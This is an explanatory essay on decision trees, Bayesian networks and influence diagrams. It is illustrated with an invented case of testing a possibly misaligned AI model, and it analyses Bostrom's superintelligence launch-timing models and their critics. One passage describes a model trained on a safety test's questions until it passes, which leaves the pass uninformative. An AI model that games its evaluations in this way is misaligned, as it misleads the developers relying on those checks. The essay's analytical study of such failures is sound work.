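# Decision trees and Bayesian networks for modelling advanced AI development

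## How decision trees and Bayesian networks work

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices open to someone and the uncertain events that may follow, drawn in the order in which that person meets them, with a value at the end of each path. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables. Its arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and each variable has a table of probabilities behind it. Either diagram lets an analyst break a question that is too big to answer in one go into smaller ones, put a number on each, and combine the numbers by the rules of probability. Solving a tree yields a best choice and its expected value. Solving a network yields the probability of any variable in it, before or after some of the others become known. (Machine-learning researchers use the name "decision tree" for a program that sorts data through a series of questions, which is a different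 thing.)

Decision trees spread from American business schools around 1960, and Bayesian networks grew out of decision analysis and artificial intelligence research in the 1970s and 1980s. Analysts have since applied them to oil drilling, medical treatment and the failure of security systems. The development of advanced AI is a newer subject, and a harder one because the events of most interest have little or no track record. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both tracing the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. It finds that most published work on AI does only one of these, and that quantitative estimates tend to overlook how the probability of one event depends on another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson,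 Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for the narrower task of deciding when an AI system increases the risk of cyberattack by an intolerable amount. It favours them because they can combine different kinds of evidence and take in more as it arrives.

Both methods can be worked by hand on a small invented case. A developer has trained a new model and believes there is a 0.2 probability that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In whatever units the developer cares about, deploying the model is worth +100 if it is aligned and −1000 if it is misaligned, and holding it back is worth 0. The developer can first run a test, which lowers the value of every outcome by 5. The test flags 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones.

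### Solving a tree from its ends

A decision tree usually shows a choice as a square and an uncertain event as a circle, and the branches leaving each one must cover every possibility without overlapping. *Introduction to Decision Trees*, a textbook chapter, adds that an event's place in the tree depends on when the decision maker learns its outcome, which may be long after it happened. In the example, training settles whether the model is aligned before the developer chooses anything, but misalignment goes at the far end of the tree because the developer learns this last.

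The first square has three branches: deploy, hold back, or test. After a test comes a circle (flag or pass), then another square (deploy or hold back), and after any deployment a circle for the truth about the model. That makes nine ends in all. The method for solving the tree is backward induction, also called rollback. One starts at the ends and works toward the beginning, taking the probability-weighted average at every circle and the best available option at every square. (When several players move in turn, each takes the option best for itself.)

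Deploying without a test gives 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1000 = −120. Holding back gives 0, so a developer who has no test should hold back.

The test branch needs the probability of a pass and the probability of misalignment after a pass. The example gives neither directly, but we can apply Bayes's rule by counting outcomes for 1,000 hypothetical models like this one. Of the 200 misaligned models, the test flags 180 and passes 20. Of the 800 aligned models, it flags 80 and passes 720. The probability of a pass is therefore 0.74, and 20 of the 740 models that pass (2.7%) are misaligned. Of the 260 flagged models, 180 (69%) are misaligned.

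The tree can now be rolled back. Deploying after a pass is worth 0.973 × 100 − 0.027 × 1000, or about 70, which beats the 0 from holding back. Deploying after a flag is worth about −662, so the developer holds back and gets 0. The average over the two results is 0.74 × 70.27 + 0.26 × 0 = 52, and subtracting 5 for the test leaves 47. The best plan is to test first and deploy only after a pass.

An expected value of 47 is an average over quite different outcomes:

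| What happens under the best plan | Probability | Value, less the price of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model passes, developer deploys | 0.72 | +95 |
| Misaligned model passes, developer deploys | 0.02 | −1005 |
| Test flags the model, developer holds back | 0.26 | −5 |

The recommended plan carries a one-in-fifty chance of the disaster that the test is meant to prevent. Averaging the outcomes is right for a decision maker who is neutral about risk. Someone who isn't can assign a different value to the disaster, or replace the money-like values with a scale that gives large losses more weight, and then solve the tree in the same way. The method doesn't determine how bad the disaster is, and in this tree holding back would become the best choice if the loss were more than 3,350 instead of 1,000.

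The sequence here (choose a test, see the result, choose an act, learn the truth) is a classic one, which Raiffa (2002) sets out in *Decision Analysis*. Howard Raiffa, a mathematician who joined Harvard in 1957, used it to teach business students. The tree itself came from game theory. Raiffa told Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that his 1957 book with Duncan Luce had already used game trees, but with objective chances that every player knew. At the business school, he let the decision maker supply the probabilities from judgement. He first drew the trees for students who could not follow the argument without them, and he came to depend on them too.

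Using judgement to supply probabilities was controversial. Many statisticians of the time would have accepted a figure for how often a test flags a misaligned model, since repeated trials could in principle reveal it, but not a probability that this particular model is misaligned. Without that probability, the second and fourth moves of the tree cannot be filled in. Colleagues at Columbia University told Raiffa that bringing in personal judgement was a step backward for a science. Raiffa liked to repeat the statistician Jimmy Savage's answer that shifting sand is a poor foundation but still better than a void. Models of advanced AI face the same problem, because no series of past launches will produce the 0.2.

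Raiffa also had early evidence that experts' probabilities can be unreliable. Around 1960, he and his colleagues and students collected probabilities from working experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. Raiffa recalls that when experts gave a range that should have contained the true value half the time, it did so only about a third of the time. The experts were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities didn't match how often the events happened. They were overconfident even on questions much closer to their daily work than the alignment of a new kind of AI system.

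### What the test is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the decision maker learns something before choosing. The best plan is worth 0 without the test and 52 with a free test, so the value of this information is 52, and the developer should buy the test at any price below that.

A perfect test would be worth more, because it would let the developer deploy in the 80% of cases where the model is aligned and hold back in the rest, for an expected value of 80. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* describes this figure as what one would pay a clairvoyant. No real test of the model can be worth more than 80 to this developer. Free information cannot lower the expected value of a single decision maker's best plan, since the decision maker can always ignore it, but it is worth nothing when the choice would be the same whatever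 the result.

The test is worth buying only if it misses less than about a third of misaligned models. Let *m* be the share it misses. Aligned models that pass still contribute 0.72 × 100 = 72, misaligned models that pass subtract 0.2 × *m* × 1000 = 200*m*, and the test costs 5. The plan is therefore worth 67 − 200*m*, which reaches zero at *m* = 0.335. If the test missed more than 36% of misaligned models, it would not be worth having even for free, because the developer would hold back even after a pass.

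False alarms matter far less than misses, because a false alarm loses 100 in value and a miss loses 1000. With a miss rate of 10%, the test could wrongly flag up to 69% of aligned models and still be worth using. This asymmetry is awkward in practice because the miss rate is harder to measure than the false alarm rate. Measuring it would require models already known to be misaligned in the way that matters.

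Changing inputs like this to see whether the conclusion changes is called sensitivity analysis. The conclusion is more robust to changes in the 0.2, since testing first remains the best plan for any prior probability of misalignment between about 1.6% and 45%. Two advisers who put that probability at 5% and 40% would value the plan at 75.5 and 9 respectively, but both should recommend testing first.

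### The same case as a Bayesian network

Suppose the developer also thinks misalignment can come from training pressure, meaning how hard the training rewarded the model for results regardless of how it got them. The developer does not know whether the pressure on this model was high or low and gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of misalignment is 0.3 under high pressure and 0.1 under low pressure, which averages to the same 0.2 as before. The test works as before.

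The network has three variables and two arrows, from training pressure (*T*) to misalignment (*M*) and from misalignment to the flag (*F*). A variable with an arrow into another is its parent. Behind each variable sits a conditional probability table, which lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. Training pressure has no parents and needs one number, 0.5. Misalignment needs two, 0.3 and 0.1, and so does the flag, 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of any complete combination of states is the product of one entry from each table:

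P(*T*, *M*, *F*) = P(*T*) × P(*M* | *T*) × P(*F* | *M*)

where the upright bar means "given". Multiplying out gives the whole joint distribution:

| Training pressure and model | With a flag | With a pass |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure, misaligned | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| High pressure, aligned | 0.035 | 0.315 |
| Low pressure, misaligned | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Low pressure, aligned | 0.045 | 0.405 |

The columns sum to 0.26 and 0.74, as they did in the tree. In a network of any size, the joint probability is likewise the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Shachter traces the idea of factoring a joint distribution along arrows to work by Wright in 1921 and Good in 1961. The computer scientist Judea Pearl brought it into artificial intelligence, and Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, explains the benefits of the factorisation.

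The first benefit of a Bayesian network is that it needs fewer numbers. A full joint table for *n* yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a million for twenty variables. A twenty-variable network in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most 80. The second benefit is consistency. Someone who writes down probabilities for each pair among three variables will normally contradict themselves without noticing, because only special combinations of pairwise probabilities fit any joint distribution. Tables that give each variable's probabilities conditional on its parents are always consistent with one another, though they may still be wrong.

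Pearl also argues that building a network relies on judgements people find easier to make. People struggle to judge how likely a long list of things is to be true together, but they can quickly say how likely a given disease is to lead to a given complication. They can also usually say whether one thing is relevant to another, even when they would hesitate to give a number.

### Passing messages after a flag

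If the test flags the model, we can update the other variables by keeping the "with a flag" column of the table and rescaling it to sum to 1. This works for eight combinations but is impractical for a million. Belief propagation reaches the same answer by passing short messages along the links. The calculation at each variable uses only that variable's own table and the messages from its neighbours.

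The first message goes from the flag up to misalignment. It is the pair (0.9, 0.1), the probabilities of a flag if the model is misaligned and if it is aligned. Training pressure, which is above misalignment in the network, alone gives probabilities of (0.2, 0.8) for misaligned and aligned. Multiplying the two pairs term by term gives (0.18, 0.08), and rescaling these so that they sum to 1 gives (0.69, 0.31), so the flag raises the probability of misalignment from 0.2 to 0.69.

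The next message, from misalignment up to training pressure, gives the probability of the flag under each level of pressure. This is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 under high pressure and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 under low pressure. Multiplying each by its prior of 0.5 gives 0.17 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.65 and 0.35. The flag therefore raises the probability of high training pressure from 0.5 to 0.65, although the test did not measure anything about the training.

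Messages also run downward. If the developer then checks the training records and finds that the pressure was low, the message from training pressure to misalignment becomes (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying this by the unchanged message from the flag, entry by entry, gives (0.09, 0.09), so the probability of misalignment becomes 0.5.

Updating a network like this can count the same evidence more than once. The flag made misalignment more likely, which made high pressure more likely, and high pressure makes misalignment more likely. A naive program would use the updated 0.65 for high pressure to raise the probability of misalignment to 0.73, then repeat the cycle and get a still higher figure, each time treating the one flag as new evidence. Avoiding this double counting was the main achievement of the first papers. *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, Pearl's 1982 conference paper, solved the problem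 for tree-shaped networks by keeping support from above a variable separate from support from below. The message a variable sends to a neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour contributed, so new evidence spreads through the network in a single pass and the updating then stops.

It is still easy to count the same evidence twice. Pearl's 1986 paper warns against using an updated belief as a new prior, but a worked example a few pages later contains this mistake. Three suspects in a murder trial have prior probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A fingerprint report raises the first suspect's probability to 0.84, and then that suspect produces a strong alibi. Pearl gives the resulting probabilities as 0.40, 0.33 and 0.26, but those figures follow only if one multiplies the fingerprint report into probabilities that already include it. Starting from the original priors, as the method requires,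 gives about 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31, which puts the second suspect slightly ahead.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

The pattern of arrows settles which variables can carry information about which. Three arrangements of three variables cover everything.

In a chain such as training pressure → misalignment → flag, learning about one end changes the probability of the other, unless the middle variable is already known. If the developer learned for certain that the model was misaligned, the flag would give no further information about training pressure.

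A common cause behaves the same way. Suppose the developer runs a second test with the same error rates. Both results depend on misalignment, so a first flag raises the probability of a second from 0.26 to 0.65. Two flags together raise the probability of misalignment to 0.95, but only if misalignment is the sole link between the tests. If the second test reuses the first test's questions and so always gives the same result, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 0.69. A network without an arrow between the two tests would still give 0.95.

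A missing arrow is a stronger claim than a present one, because it rules out a dependence whatever the numbers in the tables are. Shachter gives an example from the oil industry. The accepted model of bidding for contracts, published in 1956, assumed that once a company knew its own bid, its competitors' bids had no bearing on what the contract was worth. Companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for drilling leases on the Gulf Coast before three analysts found the mistake in 1971. Whoever wins an auction has probably overestimated the prize, and the other bidders' lower bids are evidence of that. The mistaken assumption was hidden in the model's mathematics, but a network diagram would show it through which arrows are present.

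With a common effect, by contrast, two causes point at one variable and are independent until someone observes it. Suppose half of the test's false alarms come from a software fault, present with probability 0.05, that makes the test flag every model it sees. The fault is unrelated to whether the model is misaligned, but after a flag the two become rival explanations. The probability of a fault rises from 0.05 to 0.19. If an engineer then finds the fault, the probability of misalignment falls from 0.69 back to 0.2, because a test that flags every model gives no information about misalignment. If the engineer rules the fault out, the probability of misalignment rises to 0.81.

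Once an effect has been observed, evidence for one possible cause can make another less likely, which Pearl calls explaining away. In his example, Mr Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing, then hears a radio report of an earthquake while driving home. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so burglary becomes less likely, although earthquakes and burglars don't influence each other. Tree-shaped networks cannot represent this because each variable has at most one parent. Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* extended message passing to variables with several causes.

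### Where networks become expensive

A variable with more causes needs a larger probability table. A yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no parents needs a separate probability for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of their states, which means 8 for three parents and 1,024 for ten. If each parent had three states, ten parents would need 59,049 rows. Nobody can fill in a table that large by judgement, and there are rarely enough data to estimate it. Pearl points out that people tend to think of causes in small clusters with a familiar pattern, for instance that any one of the causes is likely to produce the effect on its own, and that such a pattern needs only about *k* numbers. This greatly reduces the number of probabilities to estimate, but it requires an assumption about how the causes combine.

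Loops are the second source of extra computation. Message passing is exact on a tree because cutting any link splits the network into two separate parts. One message across that link can therefore summarise all the evidence on one side, and no piece of evidence arrives twice by different routes. Message passing is also exact when variables have several parents, provided that only one path joins any two variables. An arrow from training pressure straight to the flag would break this condition. Such an arrow would be needed if, for example, a developer in a hurry also rushed testing, so that the test caught 70% of misaligned models after high-pressure training and 90% otherwise. Training pressure would then affect the flag by two routes. If message passing continued as though there were no loop, the messages could circulate indefinitely and might not settle on the right answer.

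One remedy is to fix the variable that closes the loop at each of its values in turn, solve the rest of the network each time, and take a weighted average of the results. After a flag, misalignment has probability 0.75 if training pressure is high and 0.5 if it is low. Given the flag, high pressure has probability 0.61, so the weighted average is 0.65. Pearl describes this method and others, including merging variables into one compound variable and drawing random samples until the frequencies settle. Later software mostly groups the variables into clusters that form a tree and passes messages between the clusters. Each additional fixed variable multiplies the work, compound variables need huge tables, and sampling gives approximate answers that improve slowly. Exact calculation on arbitrary networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. This is seldom an obstacle for the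 few dozen variables in a typical hand-built model of AI risk, where the tables usually become a problem before calculation time does.

A Bayesian network can contain loops of that sort, which ignore the direction of the arrows, but by definition it cannot contain a path that follows the arrows back to its start. People often describe AI development as such a cycle, in which more capable systems attract investment and investment produces more capable systems. Shachter shows the standard way to model a cycle, using prices and quantities in a market, each of which affects the other. The method is to copy the variables for each period, so that this year's price affects this year's quantity, which affects next year's price. Similarly, capability in 2027 can affect investment in 2027, which affects capability in 2028, and no path returns to its start.

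A model that follows ten variables over twenty years, with a copy of each variable for every year, has two hundred copies. To avoid filling in new tables for every year, a modeller has to assume that the same tables apply throughout. Modellers also commonly assume that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Neither assumption is obviously safe for a technology that may affect the speed of its own development. A network without copies for each period leaves out feedback altogether.

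### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram adds choices and values to a Bayesian network, which cannot be used to recommend a decision without them. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents the diagram as a form of description that a computer can process and that people without mathematical training can read. According to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor…*, the paper had circulated only as a 1981 technical report, and copies were hard to find until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005. In a retrospective in the same issue, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall that the single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of trees.

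For the developer's problem, the diagram adds to the network two rectangles, one for the choice to test and one for the choice to deploy, and a node for value. The value depends on misalignment, on deployment and on whether the developer paid for a test. The test result gets a third state, "not available", for when there was no test. An arrow into a choice means that the decision maker will know that variable when choosing. So an arrow runs to the deployment choice from the test result but not from misalignment. Adding an arrow from misalignment to the deployment choice would turn the problem into the clairvoyant's, which is worth 80 instead of 52 before subtracting the price of the test.

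The influence diagram and the tree hold the same information in different orders. People find it natural to judge from cause to effect, such as how often a misaligned model triggers a flag, and the diagram stores the probabilities that way. The tree needs them in the order of discovery, first the probability of a flag and then the probability of misalignment given a flag. Shachter shows that converting such a diagram into a tree means reversing the arrow between cause and evidence with Bayes's rule, as counting the 1,000 models did earlier. The diagram is also more compact, because each further yes-or-no event adds one node to it but can double the number of paths in a tree. However, a tree shows each scenario from start to finish and is better suited to problems where one choice leads to entirely different events from another.

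Drawing the diagram can also expose a question that makes no sense. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model might ask how much it would be worth to know in advance whether there will be a catastrophe. But the catastrophe depends on the deployment, so an arrow from the outcome back to the choice would create a cycle, which the diagram doesn't allow. Shachter describes the same problem for a patient who wants to know whether she will recover before she chooses a treatment. The solution is to separate the part that the choice cannot affect. Whether the model *would* cause a catastrophe if deployed is already a fact, or nearly one, and knowing it in advance has a definite value.

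### Observing and intervening

The methods described so far update beliefs after an observation. Predicting the effect of changing a variable is a different calculation, and a Bayesian network can support it only if its arrows represent causes.

Shachter uses a fuel tank to explain the difference between causal and non-causal networks. A full tank is necessary to complete a mission, and a gauge indicates whether the tank is full. In one network, arrows run from the tank to both the gauge and the mission. In the other, an arrow runs from the gauge to the tank, and another from the tank to the mission. The two networks represent the same independences, and with suitable tables they give identical probabilities for every observation, so observation alone can't distinguish them. They give different results when somebody intervenes. In the first, filling the tank moves the gauge and makes the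 mission possible, while pushing the needle by hand affects neither the tank nor the mission. In the second, pushing the needle fills the tank, so only the first network is causal.

To calculate the effect of an intervention in a causal network, one deletes the arrows into the variable being controlled, sets that variable to the chosen state, and leaves the other tables unchanged. In the developer's network, observing a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 0.2 to 0.027. Suppose the developer trains the model on the test questions until it passes, and that this changes nothing else about the model. The test result no longer depends on misalignment, so the arrow between them is deleted and the probability stays at 0.2. Deploying is then worth −120, but a developer who treats the forced pass as an ordinary one will believe it is worth 70.

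Training pressure shows the opposite case. Learning what the pressure was before deciding has no value to this developer, because testing first is the best plan either way. That plan is worth 28 if the pressure was high and 66 if it was low, and the average is the 47 the developer already had. Setting the pressure to low in a new training run would raise the plan's value from 47 to 66, so the change is worth up to 19 to the developer. That figure depends on the arrow from training pressure to misalignment being causal. If the two merely tend to occur together, because ambitious projects have more of both, the same three tables fit the observations equally well, but lowering the pressure would not help.

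## A decision tree for launching superintelligence now or later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when the world should launch an AI that far exceeds human abilities, if all that counts is how long and how well the people alive today will live. His earlier work on human extinction gave great weight to future generations, but he deliberately leaves them out of this paper. He also treats the launch as a single event on one date, which he admits is a simplification.

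The simplest version is a tree with one choice and one chance event. If nobody ever launches superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average (a global life expectancy of roughly 73, less a median age a little over 30). If someone launches it now, everyone dies at once with probability *x*. Otherwise medicine improves so much that everyone has the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching gives the longer expected life if

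(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40

and this holds for any *x* below about 97%.

For the general case, let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be weights for the quality of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so launching wins if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

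If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. The 97% threshold therefore comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom calls that figure conservative because it ignores any reduction in accidents and infections, as well as exotic possibilities such as uploading minds to computers. But it is conservative only if one already accepts that superintelligence would cure ageing for nearly everyone now alive.

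### Choosing a date

A tree with only "now" and "never" leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and safety work cuts it by a fixed percentage each year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the continuous rate of decline. Meanwhile people go on dying at the ordinary rate. Expected remaining life is

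E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the years a person can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the slope of E(*t*) to zero gives the best date, and with a little rearranging the answer becomes a rule about risk: launch as soon as the remaining risk is no higher than

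(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The starting risk does not appear in this expression and affects only how long the wait lasts. Solving the model again halfway through the wait would give the same date.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The second column below comes from the formula and helps explain the pattern.

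| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
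| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. That looks like a misprint, since it repeats the neighbouring entry and Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

Slow and fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If safety work cuts the risk by only 0.1% a year, waiting another year barely makes the launch safer and exposes each person to a 2.5% chance of dying before it happens, so it is worth launching even at a very high risk. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it is worth waiting until it reaches 1%, but that takes less than two years from a starting risk of 50%. Long delays are best only when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

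If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching now gives an expected 700 years. The best plan is to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%, which gives about 910. Waiting 30 years would bring the risk down to 2%, but the expected value would be only about 668 years, less than from launching now. By then, in the model, more than half of the people alive today would have died, and their deaths count as much as deaths from AI.

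Bostrom then changes how much the extra years are worth. He first discounts future years at 3% a year, then also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally adds a degree of risk aversion typical of health economics studies. Each column below includes the changes from the columns to its left.

| Starting risk and yearly cut | Basic model | 3% discount | Life twice as good | Risk aversion |
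|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, falling 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

These preferences can move the best launch date by decades if safety research is slow, but they hardly affect it if the research is productive. Discounting at 3% a year also lowers the risk below which launching now beats never launching from 97% to 44%, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 is worth about 18. Bostrom's summary that his refinements don't overturn the basic result is fair for moderate and fast rates of progress, but not for slow ones.

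All these versions assume steady safety progress, but Bostrom expects a burst of it once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. In a further model, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after that point, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% for five more years, and at 2% from then on. The best pause then usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and it can be worth speeding up development to reach the pause sooner, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the system is 20 years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety work in the meantime cuts it by only 5% a year, a decision maker who can speed up development does best to launch 18.7 years ahead of schedule.

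It seems right that a pause is worth most when safety work is most productive, to the extent that the burst is real. The exact lengths of the pauses mostly follow from the model's assumptions. Of the 44 pauses in Bostrom's main table for this model, 32 last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows down.

Bostrom's most elaborate version is closer to the tree with a test in the previous section. The decision maker doesn't know the starting risk and considers seven values from 1% to 99% equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to the current risk. The solution is now a policy of launching sooner after passes and continuing to work after failures. Testing raises the expected value by between 0.06% and 3.6% across eight scenarios, but it doesn't always make the launch safer.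 In one scenario it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results justify launching early. Bostrom warns against reading much into the small gains, since he assumed infrequent, weak tests.

Bostrom solves the model over a grid of assumed risks and rates of progress, and leaves readers to choose the values they find plausible. None of the values in these tables is an estimate. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong in practice, such as moving development to less scrupulous developers or becoming a permanent ban, but his models include no branch or probability for any of them. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

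### A launch-or-wait tree

An illustrative two-stage tree, using Bostrom's life expectancies and invented risks, makes it easier to see which inputs matter. Launching now carries a 30% risk. Waiting ten years for more safety research cuts the risk to 5% with probability *p*; otherwise the research fails and the risk stays at 30%. The decision maker then learns whether the research succeeded and chooses between launching and never launching.

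Backward induction starts with that last choice. If the research has succeeded, launching gives the people still alive 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years, and never launching gives them 40. If it has failed, launching still gives them 980, so launching is the better choice either way.

A person alive today has a 78% chance of surviving the ten-year wait and can expect to live 8.8 years of it. Waiting is therefore worth 8.8 + 0.78 × 1330, or about 1,045 years, if the research succeeds, and about 772 if it fails. Launching now is worth 980. The value of waiting is 772 + 273*p*, which exceeds 980 only if *p* is above about 76%, so a 70% chance of cutting the risk by five-sixths would not be enough. If the same research took five years instead of ten, the threshold would be 36%, so the length of the wait matters about as much as the research's chance of success.

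Now suppose that only humanity's survival matters. Launching now gives a 70% chance of survival, and waiting and then launching gives 70% plus 25 percentage points times *p*. If we ignore other dangers, waiting is better for any *p* above zero. Two people who agree on every probability in the tree, including a *p* of 50%, could therefore give opposite advice because they value the outcomes differently.

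Ignoring other dangers can't be quite right, because never launching would then be the safest plan. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he notes that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. If other dangers threatened humanity with extinction at 0.1% a year (another invented figure), the ten-year wait would be safer for any *p* above about 3%. In the example with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best delay would be about 38 years instead of 9.4.

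Most people presumably care about both humanity's survival and the lives of people alive today. Suppose humanity's survival is worth an additional 1,400 years for each person alive today, the same as that person's own extended life. The threshold for waiting then falls from 76% to 33%. An argument about how much weight to give humanity's survival could easily matter more than further research into *p*.

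### Replies to Bostrom

Published criticism has focused on the model's value assumptions rather than its arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He predicts that people offered a 1,000-year life would not accept a 95% or even a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 to get it, and probably not a 1% chance. He has no survey data to support this, but Bostrom has little evidence on the question either. Bostrom's figure for risk aversion comes from studies of how people value years of their own life, which can't measure what they would give up for the world to continue after their death.

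Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar objection in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum. He wrote that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, but that analysing the trade-offs first is still useful and doesn't require settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify treating the result as a recommendation.

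In the same discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis, which he had set aside. He also said that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, and sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several ethical views.

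Another participant, Oliver Habryka, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that real governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving all possible future people. Habryka accepted that governments give future people less weight, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's argument is stronger on this point. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent in his model to the certain death of 97% of people, even though the second would leave some 240 million survivors.

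Other critics proposed new branches for the tree. One worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If such a life is as bad as a successful launch is good, each percentage point of its probability lowers the acceptable risk of death by two points. Another asked why Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would lengthen the best delay. In the launch-or-wait tree, if medicine alone could provide the 1,400 years, there would be no reason to launch. In Bostrom's tables, launching eventually is still best, because they include a better quality of life and a discount rate. With an 80% starting risk, a sudden fall in mortality to the level that would provide 1,400 years raises the best pause in one scenario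 from 6.3 to 18 years, or to 34 years if the discount rate is also halved.

### Growth instead of longer life

The economist Charles Jones reaches much lower tolerances for risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), mainly because the benefit in his simplest model is higher consumption. A society can run a powerful AI for *T* years. Consumption grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year carries a probability δ of extinction. The society chooses *T* to maximise

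e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

where *c*₀ is consumption today and *u* is the value people get from consumption. The solution is to switch the AI off when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches *g*/δ. As people grow richer, further riches add less and there is more to lose by dying.

In the United States, a year of life is currently worth about six times yearly consumption per person. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the society should stop when this ratio reaches ten. If the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With a more sharply curved function, also common in economics, the society should stop after about 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never start with either function.

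The shape of the curve matters even more if AI could make consumption infinite. Under the logarithm, the gain would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Under the second curve, infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from six to seven times today's annual consumption, which justifies a one-off risk of up to about 14%. Bostrom notes that the society in Jones's model tolerates far more risk once AI also reduces mortality. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, and they are the only benefit in Bostrom's basic model.

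### When the probability is only a range

Suppose that instead of giving *p* a single value, the decision maker says only that it lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Waiting is worth between 936 and 1,017 years, and launching now is worth 980, so neither option is better across the whole range. A cautious rule, which compares the worst expected values, favours launching now. A more permissive rule, which keeps every option that is best for at least one probability in the range, allows both. For one option to be better across the whole range, the range would have to lie entirely above or entirely below 0.76.

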